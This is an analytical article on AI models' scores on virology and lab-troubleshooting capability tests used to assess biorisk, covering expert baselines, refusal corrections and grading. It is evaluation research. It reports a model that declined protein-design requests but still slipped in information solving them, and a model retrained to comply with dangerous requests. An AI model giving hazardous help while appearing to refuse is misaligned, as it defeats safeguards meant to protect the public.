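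SecureBio itself is more cautious. It says that the VCT does not measure how hazardous a model is, and that all the methods in the test are standard ones that researchers use every day. SecureBio accepts "to some degree" the objection that only an expert could ask such detailed questions. But it replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner to the point where an experiment fails, and that the VCT covers the problems where virologists think people are most likely to need an experienced colleague.

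This reply is plausible, but the VCT doesn't test it. Each VCT question includes a complete description written by a specialist who knew which details mattered. In the houseplant example, a novice who had never run the control tube couldn't have told the model that the control had worked. A real conversation might go better than the test, because it could include a follow-up question from the model about a control, or worse, because the user could misreport what happened. Cai himself calls the VCT "pretty limited" because it measures only a single exchange.

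SecureBio also asked some of the participating virologists whether a model with these scores would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, yet none was using language models at work at the time. A test was therefore more likely than experts' daily experience to show what the models could do.

Some of the test's answer keys may be wrong, and this has not been resolved. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which different models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer, which could mean that the models share a mistake or that the experts are wrong. Ho and Berg think the questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on, but they consider it implausible that half the answers are wrong, given how carefully SecureBio reviewed them. A few wrong keys would make little difference to the comparison between experts and o3, which scored 43.8%,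 but they would matter more as scores rise. Hindustan Times reports that the 2026 models already score 55% to 61%.

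## Scores since mid-2025 on the virology test and three tests built like it

In April 2026, a year after the first VCT results, SecureBio gave the same 322 questions to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model scored 52.0%, compared with 43.8% for o3, and outscored every virologist who had taken the test. It also placed in the 100th percentile on three newer SecureBio tests, which cover molecular biology, human pathogens and rare specialist knowledge.

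### Ahead of every virologist

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions for a week, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. It ran the newer version at a very high reasoning setting and repeated each test at least ten times. The model didn't refuse any VCT questions, and no other model SecureBio had tested scored higher.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had outscored all the experts a little earlier, with a lower overall score. Outscoring all of them was a small step up from 2025, when o3 beat 34 of the 36 virologists. The expert percentile has now reached its maximum, but the best model still gets almost half the questions wrong, so only accuracy can show further progress.

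SecureBio reports the 52.0% with a margin of ±0.3 points. A margin that small can only describe how much the score varies when the model answers the same questions again. If SecureBio had written a different set of 322 questions of the same kind, the score would typically shift by about

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 322) = 2.8 percentage points

so a difference of a point or two between models says little about which one is better at virology.

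Three SecureBio specialists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also talked with the two versions for about 22 hours. When one specialist asked for experiments to follow up on a set of samples, the model proposed a series that largely matched a study not yet published. It then interpreted two of the study's figures correctly. Both versions were more open about the limits of their knowledge than o3 had been, and sometimes declined to guess.

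The specialists found that the newer version occasionally misread a paper and, when they asked further questions, reinforced its false conclusion until they pointed out the error. A multiple-response test can't detect this because it has no follow-up questions.

### Molecular biology, human pathogens and rare knowledge

The VCT leaves out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine methods that a panel of experts considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) comes closer to the hazardous material, covering practical work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse, including certain influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses. Both tests use text-only multiple-response questions with exact-match scoring.

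World Class Bio (WCB) has a different format, with questions that require free-text answers. They cover knowledge that SecureBio believes only a handful of specialists have, such as how a finding in one species carries over to another. According to Reflection, the 96 questions belong to 46 research scenarios with up to six questions each. A model that misunderstands one scenario can get several questions wrong, which makes the score less reliable than one based on 96 unrelated questions.

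The table shows how the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 did on all four tests. The MBCT and HPCT question counts are from the editions that Reflection used.

| Test | Questions | Expert reference | GPT-5.5 pre-release | Relative score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 22.1% | 52.0% | +135% | 38% |
| MBCT | 200 | 33% | 56.2% | +70% | 35% |
| HPCT | 100 | 31% | 64.7% | +109% | 49% |
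| WCB | 96 | 14% | 53.2% | +280% | 46% |

The relative score of +280% on WCB is high mostly because so few biologists can answer its questions. The model closed about the same share of the gap on WCB as on HPCT.

The VCT and WCB references are based on the experts' mean score, while the MBCT and HPCT references are based on their median, so the model's leads on the four tests are not strictly comparable.

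Experts found MBCT and HPCT about equally hard, but the model scored 8.5 points higher on HPCT, the test with the more dangerous subject matter. The model may have done better on HPCT because scientists have published so much about influenza viruses and coronaviruses. Part of the difference could also be chance, since one test has 100 questions and the other has 200.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without the developer's filters and retrain it. Reflection ran its own open-weight model, Beam, and 12 others three times on each of the four tests. None of the models could use tools or search the web.

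All 13 models beat the expert reference on two tests, scoring 48.3% to 61% on HPCT and 43.2% to 59.3% on MBCT. On the text-only questions of the revised VCT, GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T at 55.5%. Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52%. Experts had scored 21.1% on the same questions. Kimi K3 had the highest score on WCB, at 47.9%.

The best open-weight models are close to the GPT-5.5 pre-release version. Kimi K3 scored 59.3% on MBCT, three points higher than GPT-5.5, but SecureBio and Reflection used different settings, and a three-point gap on 200 questions could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 was ahead by almost four points on HPCT and five on WCB. Reflection used a jury of three open-weight models to grade the WCB answers, so part of the WCB gap might be due to the graders.

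The open-weight models' rankings are less informative than their scores. Beam came first on HPCT but eighth on both MBCT and WCB. The top five models on HPCT were within one percentage point of each other, or one question on the 100-question test.

Scores from a much weaker model show how low the expert reference scores are. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a fairly small open-weight model for programming with three open-weight models from 2025. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

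| Test | Experts | Code World Model | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text-only | 22.0% | 23.8% ± 6.2 | 40.7% ± 8.3 |
| HPCT | 31.0% | 31.2% ± 7.8 | 48.1% ± 8.8 |
| MBCT | 33.0% | 32.7% ± 5.8 | 47.4% ± 6.2 |

Code World Model was level with the experts on all three tests, even though Meta built it to write and analyse computer code. Meta's margins are much wider than SecureBio's because they include the uncertainty from using a limited number of questions. But Meta treats the expert scores as exact, giving them a margin of ±0.0. Those scores come from a small group of people who each answered only some of the questions, so they are probably at least as uncertain as the model scores.

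Meta argued that Code World Model adds little risk because it does no better than other open-weight models, and Reflection applied a similar standard to Beam. Neither company used the expert scores to decide whether its model was safe to release. By this reasoning, a model with any score, even twice the experts', is acceptable if similar models are already available, so each release makes the next one easier to justify.

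### Which VCT scores are comparable

TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks model scores, lists a VCT score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives 65.5% for that model, and SpaceXAI reports 67.4% for Grok 4.6. These scores come from at least three versions of the test, so they should not be plotted on one chart. A dash means that the source of the model's score does not give an expert score.

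| Model | Version of the VCT | Model score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | original, all 322 questions | 43.8% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.5 pre-release | original, all 322 questions | 52.0% | 22.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | original, 101 text-only questions | 40.7% | 22.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | revised, 107 text-only questions | 56.4% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | unclear | 48% | – |
| Grok 4.5 | with images, format unclear | 65.5% | – |
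| Grok 4.6 | with images, format unclear | 67.4% | – |

GLM-5.2 faced no image questions, so its score of 56.4% doesn't show that it is better at virology than the GPT-5.5 pre-release version. More than two thirds of the original test's questions require reading an image. A model that got 60% of the text-only questions and 48% of the image questions right would score 52% on the original test but 60% on a text-only version.

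Experts did about equally well on the whole original test, its text-only part and the revised text-only part, so images evidently made little difference to them. But virologists look at cell cultures and gels every day, so their scores don't help to convert a model's text-only score into a whole-test score, or the reverse.

The revised edition has 279 questions instead of 322, and Reflection gives no reason for the reduction. The image questions fell from 221 to 172, while the text-only questions rose from 101 to 107. SecureBio must therefore have written new text-only questions or rewritten some image questions so that they no longer needed the image, as well as removing others.

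The reason for the change determines whether scores on the revised test should be higher or lower. Suppose SecureBio had only removed questions, and a model had answered 167 of the original 322 correctly, a score of 52%. If the model got all 43 removed questions wrong, perhaps because the answer keys were faulty, its new score would be 167 / 279 = 60%. If it got them all right, perhaps because they had become too easy to be useful, its new score would be 124 / 279 = 44%.

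The Grok scores are the hardest to place. Taken at face value, Grok 4.5 is 13.5 points ahead of the GPT-5.5 pre-release version. Both model cards describe the VCT as a test with images and report results without safeguards, but they don't specify the number of questions or the answer format. If xAI used questions with four options and one correct answer, a model that knew 52% of the answers and guessed the rest would score

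52% + 48% × 25% = 64%

which is close to Grok 4.5's score. Meta's results on an internal biology test show that such a large effect is realistic. Four models scored between 69.5% and 76.5% on its single-answer questions but only between 28.7% and 42.2% on its multiple-response questions, although the two sets cover the same kind of material.

Grok 4.5 might therefore be no better than GPT-5.5 at virology, or far better. Comparing the two Grok models is more reliable, provided SpaceXAI tested both in the same way. Grok 4.6 scored 1.9 points higher than Grok 4.5, a gain the company calls a small uptick.

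SecureBio now publishes a dashboard of its own test results. SecureBio says it runs every model with the same configuration, which makes the dashboard a better basis for a chart than scores from different companies' safety reports.

### How refusals distort the scores

Some models decline to answer questions that look dangerous. A tester can count a refusal as a wrong answer, which gives the raw score, or leave it out, which gives the refusal-corrected score. If a model refuses a share r of the questions,

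raw score = (1 − r) × refusal-corrected score

Neither the raw score nor the refusal-corrected score measures what the model would have scored if it had answered every question. For example, a hypothetical model might know the answers to 70% of the 60 routine questions on a test and 45% of the 40 more hazardous ones. It would score 60% if it answered all 100. If it refused the hazardous ones, its raw score would be 42% and its refusal-corrected score would be 70%. The raw score would understate its knowledge, and the corrected score would overstate it because the harder questions are left out.

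This problem affects SecureBio's HPCT ranking. Two models had higher refusal-corrected scores than the GPT-5.5 pre-release version, which refused only 0.1% of the questions. One of them, GPT-5.4, refused 35%. Its corrected score must have been above 64.7%. If it was 65%, GPT-5.4 could have scored anywhere from 42% to 77% on the whole test, depending on how many of the refused questions it would have got right. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 knows more than the GPT-5.5 version.

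The other was Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90% of HPCT's 100 questions. It answered fewer than ten per run, so its corrected score is almost no indication of how it would have done on the questions it refused. It also had the highest corrected score on MBCT, where it refused more than half the questions.

On WCB, the models refused far less, but the correction still changes their order. The GPT-5.5 pre-release version scored 53.2% and refused 4.9%. SecureBio ranks that score second among all the models it has tested, but reports higher refusal-corrected scores for three earlier OpenAI models, so the 53.2% is almost certainly a raw score. Correcting it gives 53.2 / 0.951 = 55.9%. The three earlier models' raw scores can be calculated from their corrected scores and their refusal rate of about 16%.

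| Model | Share refused | Raw score | Refusal-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 16% | about 53% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 16% | about 48% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 16% | about 47% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.5 pre-release | 4.9% | 53.2% | 55.9% |

GPT-5.5's raw score is five or six points higher than those of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but its corrected score is slightly lower than theirs. Most of the apparent progress on this test therefore comes from models answering more of the questions, and SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the content filter off.

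Reflection counts refusals as wrong answers on the VCT, MBCT and HPCT and doesn't report how many there were. On WCB, it reports scores both with refusals counted as wrong and with them left out. Beam refused 4.9% of the WCB questions, and leaving these out raised its score from 37.9% to 39.8% and its rank from eighth to sixth.

The raw score, with all safeguards on, is closer to what an ordinary user gets. The corrected score is usually a better estimate of the knowledge in the model when refusals are rare. That knowledge matters more for open-weight models, because users can retrain them to stop refusing. Meta acknowledges that it didn't test Code World Model after such retraining.

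A refusal can also contain the answer. On a separate set of protein-design tasks, the GPT-5.5 pre-release version often declined the request, offered a harmless alternative and then included information that solved the original task. On some of these tasks, the share of correct results was higher than the share of attempts without a refusal, so counting every refusal as a failure would have missed some correct results.

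### Why the VCT score rose only eight points in a year

Between June 2024 and April 2025, the best available VCT score rose from 26.9% to 43.8%, or about 1.7 points a month. Over the next year, from o3 to the GPT-5.5 pre-release version, it rose by 8.2 points, or 0.7 a month. Exact-match scoring doesn't explain the slowdown. If every question had five statements and errors were independent, the models' error rate per statement would have fallen by about a third in the first ten months, from 23% to 15%, and by about a fifth in the next twelve, to 12%.

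Part of the apparent slowdown comes from starting the count at o3, which was well ahead of its competitors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released a month before o3, scored 37.6%. Scores rose about 1.2 points a month up to Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 1.1 points a month from there to April 2026. This comparison isn't neutral, because it leaves out the record-holder, but it shows how strongly the result depends on o3.

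Faulty questions are a poor explanation for the later rise in scores being smaller than the earlier one. Wrong answer keys lower good models' scores in every year, so they shrink both rises by the same proportion. The revised edition, which has 49 fewer image questions than the original, allows a rough upper estimate of the effect. If all 49 had wrong keys and neither model got any of them right, o3 would have scored 52% on the remaining 273 questions and GPT-5.5 61%. The rise would be just under ten points instead of eight.

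Faulty answer keys could cause a real slowdown only if the highest achievable score were not much above 52%. Nearly half of the keys would have to be wrong, which is unlikely because Reflection notes that virology experts developed and reviewed the questions.

Image reading could account for more of it. If models had made no progress on image questions, the text-only score would have had to rise by 26 points to produce an overall gain of 8.2. That is a lot, but text-only scores could plausibly have outpaced image scores by a smaller margin. The best text-only score of an open-weight model rose from around 39% for DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, to 56.4% for GLM-5.2. The comparison is loose because the test changed in between and open-weight models started further behind, but it suggests that text-only scores have kept rising at a good pace. Separate text and image scores for o3 and GPT-5.5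 would show whether image questions are holding back the leading models' scores.

There is also some evidence of a real slowdown. On WCB, which has no images, the refusal-corrected scores of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are within about a point of each other. On the revised VCT's text-only questions, Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 both scored 50.5%, and GLM-5.3 scored lower than GLM-5.2. However, each family's releases were close together, and small gains are hard to detect on tests of about 100 questions.

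Developers might also have slowed progress deliberately by removing hazardous biology from the training data. SecureBio has written 542 prompts to help them decide what to exclude and what to refuse. But if OpenAI had removed much practical virology from GPT-5.5's training data, that should have lowered its HPCT score first, and HPCT was its best result of the four tests.

The scores within the year show no sign of levelling off. If the 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is from the original test, models gained about four points in the seven months after o3 and another four in the next five. Hindustan Times reports scores of 55% to 61% for 2026 models, higher than any SecureBio had measured by April. Those scores must come from either later models or a different version of the test, and they would mean that progress has sped up again only if they come from later models.

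## Open-ended troubleshooting and protocol tests, where results disagree

AISI first saw a model outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024. More than a year later, OpenAI reported that its best model was still behind the median scientist on its own troubleshooting test. Both organisations used open-ended questions, and their experts scored similarly, with 44% on AISI's biology troubleshooting and 42% on OpenAI's test, but the models' scores differed widely. The best systems AISI tested, from releases up to October 2025, reached about 84%. In OpenAI's August 2025 comparison, the highest-scoring model, o3, was below 42%.

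### AISI's questions, photographs and protocols

AISI has two private sets of open-ended questions, Biology QA and Chemistry QA, with more than 280 questions each. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. AISI reports results on the troubleshooting questions in each set separately. It also tests models on laboratory photographs and has them write complete protocols.

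| AISI test | Expert baseline | First model above it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | start of 2024 |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | mid-2024 |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting with images, three tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | mid-2025 |

AISI gives a single date, mid-2024, for troubleshooting as a whole, so that date may be right for only one of the two subjects. It reports trends rather than results for named models, so outsiders can't match these crossings to particular releases.

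On the biology questions, AISI found that models scored 40% below the experts in 2022 and 60% above them in 2025, or about 23% and 61% relative to an expert baseline of 38%. Models scored about 84% on the troubleshooting questions, 23 points above their 2025 score on the whole set, while the experts did only 6 points better on troubleshooting. The models' larger gain is surprising if practical know-how is the hardest thing for models to learn from text. One possible reason is that AISI wrote these questions to simulate common problems, which people discuss at length in manuals and online forums.

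Models' lead was smaller in chemistry, where experts scored 48% on the full set and AISI describes the models as catching up quickly.

The biology baseline is a little uncertain. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives biology PhD holders an average of 40% to 50% on the same questions for which the chart gives 38%. A model scoring 61% would be 22% ahead of a 50% baseline in relative terms, compared with 60% ahead of a 38% baseline. Models would still have passed the experts, but perhaps not as early as the start of 2024.

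AISI runs each question ten times per model, or 20 times for image questions, and averages the results, so a model that answers a question correctly in six of ten runs scores 0.6 on it. Averaging removes most of the random variation between runs. The choice of questions still adds uncertainty, but with 280 questions this is only about three percentage points, far too small to account for a lead of 20 points or more.

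Models passed the experts on image questions a year later than on text questions. AISI says that until shortly before then, their answers to image questions were far worse than the advice a novice could get from a PhD student in a relevant laboratory.

AISI scores the feasibility of written protocols on a 10-point scale. Two grading models assign the score, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. AISI checked the scale by having a selection of protocols carried out in a wet lab. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. A model writes in seconds what takes an expert several hours, and novices with a model were more likely to produce a feasible protocol than novices with only the internet.

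AISI counts protocol writing among the tasks on which models now outperform PhD-level experts. A score of 5 is the threshold for a feasible protocol, so reaching it doesn't by itself show that a model outperforms experts, whose protocols might score well above 5.

Models did worse when they had to get a whole chain of steps right. AISI gave them web search and bioinformatics software and asked them to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The models could find the necessary sequences in online databases, even when the instructions didn't name them. But they struggled to complete the design, partly because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

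### OpenAI's tests with planted errors

ProtocolQA began as a multiple-choice test. FutureHouse, a research organisation that wants to automate science, released it in July 2024 as part of LAB-Bench, a set of 2,457 questions in eight categories. Rodriques (2024) says LAB-Bench should show whether a model can perform the tasks that research requires, whereas most science tests measure knowledge.

OpenAI rewrote 108 of the ProtocolQA questions as open-ended, short-answer questions. Each question gives a commonly published protocol with a serious error planted in it, and the test-taker has to say how to fix the protocol. OpenAI considers this version harder and more realistic than the original.

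It is harder because there are many more possible answers. Suppose a test-taker dismisses each correct line of a protocol with 80% probability, never dismisses the faulty line, and guesses among the lines that remain. With n candidates, the chance of naming the faulty one is

(1 − 0.8ⁿ) / (0.2 × n)

Suppose a test-taker never dismisses the line with the error, dismisses each correct line 80% of the time, and guesses among the lines left. They would find the error 74% of the time with four answer options, but only 20% of the time in a 25-line protocol with no options. Even if they dismissed correct lines 95% of the time, they would find the error in only 58% of the 25-line protocols.

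OpenAI gave the 108 open-ended questions to 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of wet-lab experience. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score was 54%. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model scored below both baselines, including o3, which scored highest.

The protocols in ProtocolQA are public, so a model may have seen the correct versions in training. OpenAI built a second test, TroubleshootingBench, from protocols that aren't available online. Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote out procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They wrote three questions about each protocol. Each question introduced a subtle or realistic mistake in carrying out the protocol and described the resulting failure. Other experts reviewed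 the questions.

The test has 156 questions on 52 protocols. OpenAI tested 12 other PhD experts and uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its threshold for models. In August 2025, o3 again scored highest, and every model was again below the threshold. Experts evidently found this test harder than ProtocolQA, since their 80th-percentile score is lower than the median expert score on ProtocolQA.

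### Scores of later models

OpenAI has kept both tests in its 2026 system cards. It plots the scores in charts and comments on them in a sentence or less.

| System card | ProtocolQA, open-ended | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | all models below 42% and 54% | all models below 36.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | all models below 42% and 54% | similar to the GPT-5.2 models |
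| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | all models below 54% | slightly above earlier models |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | all models below 54% | plotted without comment |

In March 2026, OpenAI stopped comparing its models with the median expert score of 42%. It wrote only that all models were below the consensus score of 54%, and it used the same wording for GPT-5.5 a month later. The simplest explanation is that at least one model had reached 42% by March.

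It may have happened before February. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) repeats the August 2025 card's sentence about ProtocolQA word for word, so OpenAI may have copied it without checking it against the new scores. A literature review posted online in mid-2026 gives GPT-5.3-Codex 43.8%, just above the median, which contradicts OpenAI's sentence. The figure could be correct, but it is also o3's well-known score on the VCT, so the reviewer may have confused the two tests.

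On 108 questions, a score near 43% has a standard error of almost five points, so models scoring 43.8% and 41% would both be roughly level with the median scientist. Models therefore plausibly passed the median scientist sometime between August 2025 and March 2026. No model in OpenAI's comparisons had passed the consensus baseline by April 2026.

Refusals don't explain the low scores. OpenAI found that the models in its February comparison refused or gave deliberately incomplete answers to fewer than 4% of the questions on either test. If a model scored 41% with all of those answers marked wrong, excluding them would raise its score by less than two percentage points.

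The 2026 cards compare models' TroubleshootingBench scores with each other and no longer mention whether they are below 36.4%. Progress seems to have been slow, at least from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

Results also differ between tests for a single model. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat all the experts on SecureBio's written tests, but OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 didn't reach the consensus of 19 scientists on ProtocolQA.

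### Different expert baselines

The results disagree partly because the two organisations use different expert baselines. AISI compares models with an average PhD holder, while OpenAI uses a median, a consensus or the 80th percentile, depending on the test.

On TroubleshootingBench, this could explain the whole conflict. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so a model could outscore nine of them without reaching it. The August 2025 result is therefore compatible with o3 scoring well above the typical expert.

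The March and April 2026 statements about ProtocolQA are equally compatible with AISI's results. A model that scored 48% would have outscored the median scientist but not the consensus, and OpenAI would describe it as underperforming.

The date at which models pass experts can shift by more than a year depending on which expert score is the baseline. OpenAI has another test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, a multiple-choice set that it made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The experts' consensus score is 80%, which suggests that this is the test in the o1 system card of December 2024, where every model had already passed the expert median of 57%. By August 2025, according to OpenAI, all models had also passed the experts' 80th percentile of 63%, but none had passed the consensus score. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that three models beat 80% only if refusals counted as correct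 answers. In April, it reported that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67% with refusals excluded. Models therefore passed the consensus score about 16 months after the median.

The August 2025 result on ProtocolQA is different because the models scored below the median as well. Using an average instead of a median wouldn't close a gap of this size. A stricter baseline wouldn't have changed AISI's result either. If AISI's experts had formed a consensus and gained the same 12 points as OpenAI's, they would have scored 56%, still 28 points below the best models.

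OpenAI's baselines can also change between system cards. By February 2026, OpenAI had replaced the 40% human average for its 350 virology questions with a median expert score of 22.1%, although it still described the questions in the same words. In relative terms, a model that scores 50% is 25% above the old baseline and 126% above the new one.

### Planted errors and real problems

In both of OpenAI's open-ended tests, the question writers planted the errors. VCT questions come from problems that virologists encountered in their own work, and models do far better than experts on them. Models might therefore be good at troubleshooting real problems but poor at finding planted errors.

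A plausible explanation is that a bad result often has several possible causes, and the question-writer may not choose the one most common in real laboratories. In the houseplant example, a reaction with no product could result from a poor leaf extract, a failed reagent or a temperature too low to separate the DNA strands. If the writer has changed the temperature, an answer about the extract is wrong, even if it would be sensible in practice. An expert who checks each line for an odd value therefore has an advantage over a model that recalls the usual causes.

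But models can also do badly on real problems. The company Gamow Labs built a test called LabBench, unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, from the records of actual drug-discovery and genomics experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) describes 20 tasks in which an AI agent receives the records a laboratory had at a certain point and must commit to the next step. The agent does not see the laboratory's own interpretation or decision, and its answer is scored on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

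| Model | Criteria met | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | 34–48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | 33–49% |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% | 23–37% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% | 23–34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 13–24% |

The models tested date from September 2026 or shortly before, and the best met about 40% of the criteria. Reilly and colleagues found that the agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the knowledge they needed.

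The scores don't show that experts would do better. Answers are judged against one laboratory's decision, and another competent biologist might have chosen a different experiment for good reasons. Gamow Labs also reworked tasks that a solver passed too easily, which lowers scores by design. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, the margins of error are wide. Still, scores this low would be hard to explain if real problems were generally easy for models.

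How much of the work the question-writer has already done may matter more than where a problem comes from. A virologist who writes a VCT question picks out the details that matter and leaves out weeks of irrelevant notes. AISI's image questions imitate a novice who already knows what to ask about. In ProtocolQA, the decisive detail sits among many correct ones, and in LabBench it is somewhere in a laboratory's records. On this view, models are better than experts at explaining a well-described problem but less reliable at finding the detail that needs explaining. The success of one-sentence hints in LabBench fits this view. So does the 25-line example, where a small chance of being distracted by each correct line adds up to a large chance of missing the error.

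This explanation is a guess, since the tests also differ in subject, format and grading. One way to test it would be to give models and experts the same ProtocolQA questions with most of the correct lines removed. If the models' scores rose much more than the experts' did, finding the error would be the main difficulty.

OpenAI's latest test also moves towards unselected material. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which OpenAI published on 6 November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine wet-lab tasks on raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that tests built on figures from scientific papers may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday laboratory work. Researchers choose figures that show a result clearly, but the raw images from the same experiment might include a smeared gel, a mislabelled lane and a control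 that half worked, and someone has to decide which to trust.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra does better on these tasks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short on some of them. It presents the test as a step towards reliable help in the laboratory, a more modest aim than outscoring experts. A model could outscore virologists on difficult virology questions and still be a poor assistant if it misreads routine data.

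### Prompting, browsing and extra training

Testers can get very different scores from the same model, depending on how much effort they put into instructions, tools and repeated attempts. AISI raised a model's score on computer-hacking tests by nearly 10 percentage points by giving it better instructions and tools. OpenAI describes its own biology results as a lower bound because more effort of this kind could raise the scores. If AISI put more effort into getting good answers, that alone would make the models it tested look better.

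OpenAI's August 2025 experiment makes this unlikely as the main explanation. To find out what a malicious user could achieve with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a version of it to comply with dangerous requests, browse the web and use expert data related to biological risk. After comments from outside reviewers, it added training data on finding errors in protocols. Few testers do this much to raise a model's score, yet even at the highest reasoning setting the model scored below the median scientist on ProtocolQA. The experiment's weakness is that gpt-oss-120b was less capable than o3, and OpenAI did not give o3 the same extra training.

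Web access should also have helped, because the protocols in ProtocolQA are widely published and a model that found the original could compare it with the altered version. OpenAI allowed browsing in August 2025, with the same precautions against cheating as on its virology questions. In February 2026, it turned browsing off for its Codex models to keep them from finding the answers. Some of the newer scores may therefore be lower than they would have been with browsing, which makes it harder to judge from OpenAI's cards how much the models improved.

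Even a gain of 10 points from better prompting would be small beside the difference between AISI's 84% and a score below 42%.

### How strictly the graders mark

AISI says it is still working on how to validate the language models that grade its open-ended answers. If a grader scores models' answers too high, models could appear to outperform experts when they do not.

Ordinary grading mistakes can't account for a difference this large, however. Suppose a model's true score was 42% and the grader accepted all of its correct answers. To arrive at 84%, the grader would also have to accept a share p of the wrong ones, where

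42% + 58% × p = 84%

so p would be 72%. A grader that passed nearly three quarters of all wrong answers would barely agree with human experts. If answers are simply right or wrong, its agreement would be about 0.1 on Krippendorff's alpha, whereas AISI reports 0.75 to 0.90 for its grader.

Different marking rules are a more plausible explanation, because human graders who follow the same rules would agree with the automated grader. An open-ended answer about a failed experiment can name several possible causes, which is why LABBench2 questions call for a single error. The same model can get very different scores on a test that gives credit if the right cause appears anywhere in the answer and on one that accepts only a single cause.

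For example, a model might score 84% under the generous rule, where it can list three causes, but only 40% if it has to choose one. An expert who writes down only the most likely cause might score 43% under either rule. With these invented numbers, the model is far ahead of the expert under the generous rule and slightly behind under the other, much as in the actual results.

This is possible because AISI's answers are long enough to discuss several causes, while OpenAI wants short answers to questions with one planted error. But AISI's graders may well mark an answer that buries the right cause in a list as only partially correct. In that case the generous rule would explain only part of the difference in results.

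The better scoring rule depends on what the score is for. A researcher with time and reagents can try three suggestions in turn, so a list that contains the right cause is useful. If each attempt takes two weeks, a single correct answer is much more useful, because trying the two wrong suggestions on the list first could waste a month.

The marking rules and the way the questions present the problem seem the most likely of the four explanations for the August 2025 conflict. Different baselines seem to explain most of what remained in 2026. Grading one set of answers from models and experts by both rules would show how much of the difference comes from marking. Until then, AISI's result is good evidence that models give better advice than the average PhD holder on common, well-described problems. OpenAI's result is also good evidence that models in mid-2025 were still worse than the median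 scientist at finding a single error in a long protocol.

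## How the expert scores were obtained and how much they can bear

A model's lead over experts depends on the experts' score as much as on the model's. On the troubleshooting tests, the expert scores come from small groups of specialists, and several of the likely errors would make those scores too low. A large error of this kind would erase the earliest and narrowest leads, but not the largest ones.

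### Who took the tests

The table combines what SecureBio, Reflection, OpenAI and AISI report about their experts. The VCT's time limit comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the group size of 36 fits the published percentiles. A dash means these sources don't give that detail for that test.

| Test | Experts | Questions matched to speciality | Time per question | Internet | Pay | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
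| VCT | 36 virologists | yes | 15–30 minutes | yes | – | mean 22.1% |
| MBCT | biologists, number – | yes | – | – | – | 33%, above the median |
| HPCT | biologists, number – | yes | – | – | – | 31%, above the median |
| World Class Bio | PhD-level biologists, number – | apparently | – | – | – | 14%, above the mean |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 19 PhD scientists with over a year in a wet lab | – | – | – | – | median 42%, consensus 54% |
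| TroubleshootingBench | 12 PhD scientists | – | – | – | – | 80th percentile 36.4% |
| OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | PhD scientists, number – | – | – | – | – | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% |
| AISI biology troubleshooting | PhD holders or equivalent, number – | relevant field | – | – | – | average 44% |

The VCT has the best-documented baseline of the eight. An online summary of its results, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, also mentions the experts' internet access.

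SecureBio matched VCT questions to experts by specialty, which makes it much less likely that a low expert score only shows that a specialist in one virus knows little about another. The matching can't be perfect, because the experts chose their own labels, and someone who lists cell culture may never have worked with the cells in a particular question.

The objection that experts worked outside their fields applies better to TroubleshootingBench. Its protocols span several fields, and OpenAI's model card doesn't mention matching experts to protocols. If all 12 experts answered everything, geneticists were troubleshooting virology protocols. That would have lowered the expert score models had to reach, and in August 2025 every model was still below it. Most errors that lower expert scores cast doubt on a model's lead over the experts but make a model's failure to reach them more convincing.

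### How exact-match scoring turns a small edge into a doubling

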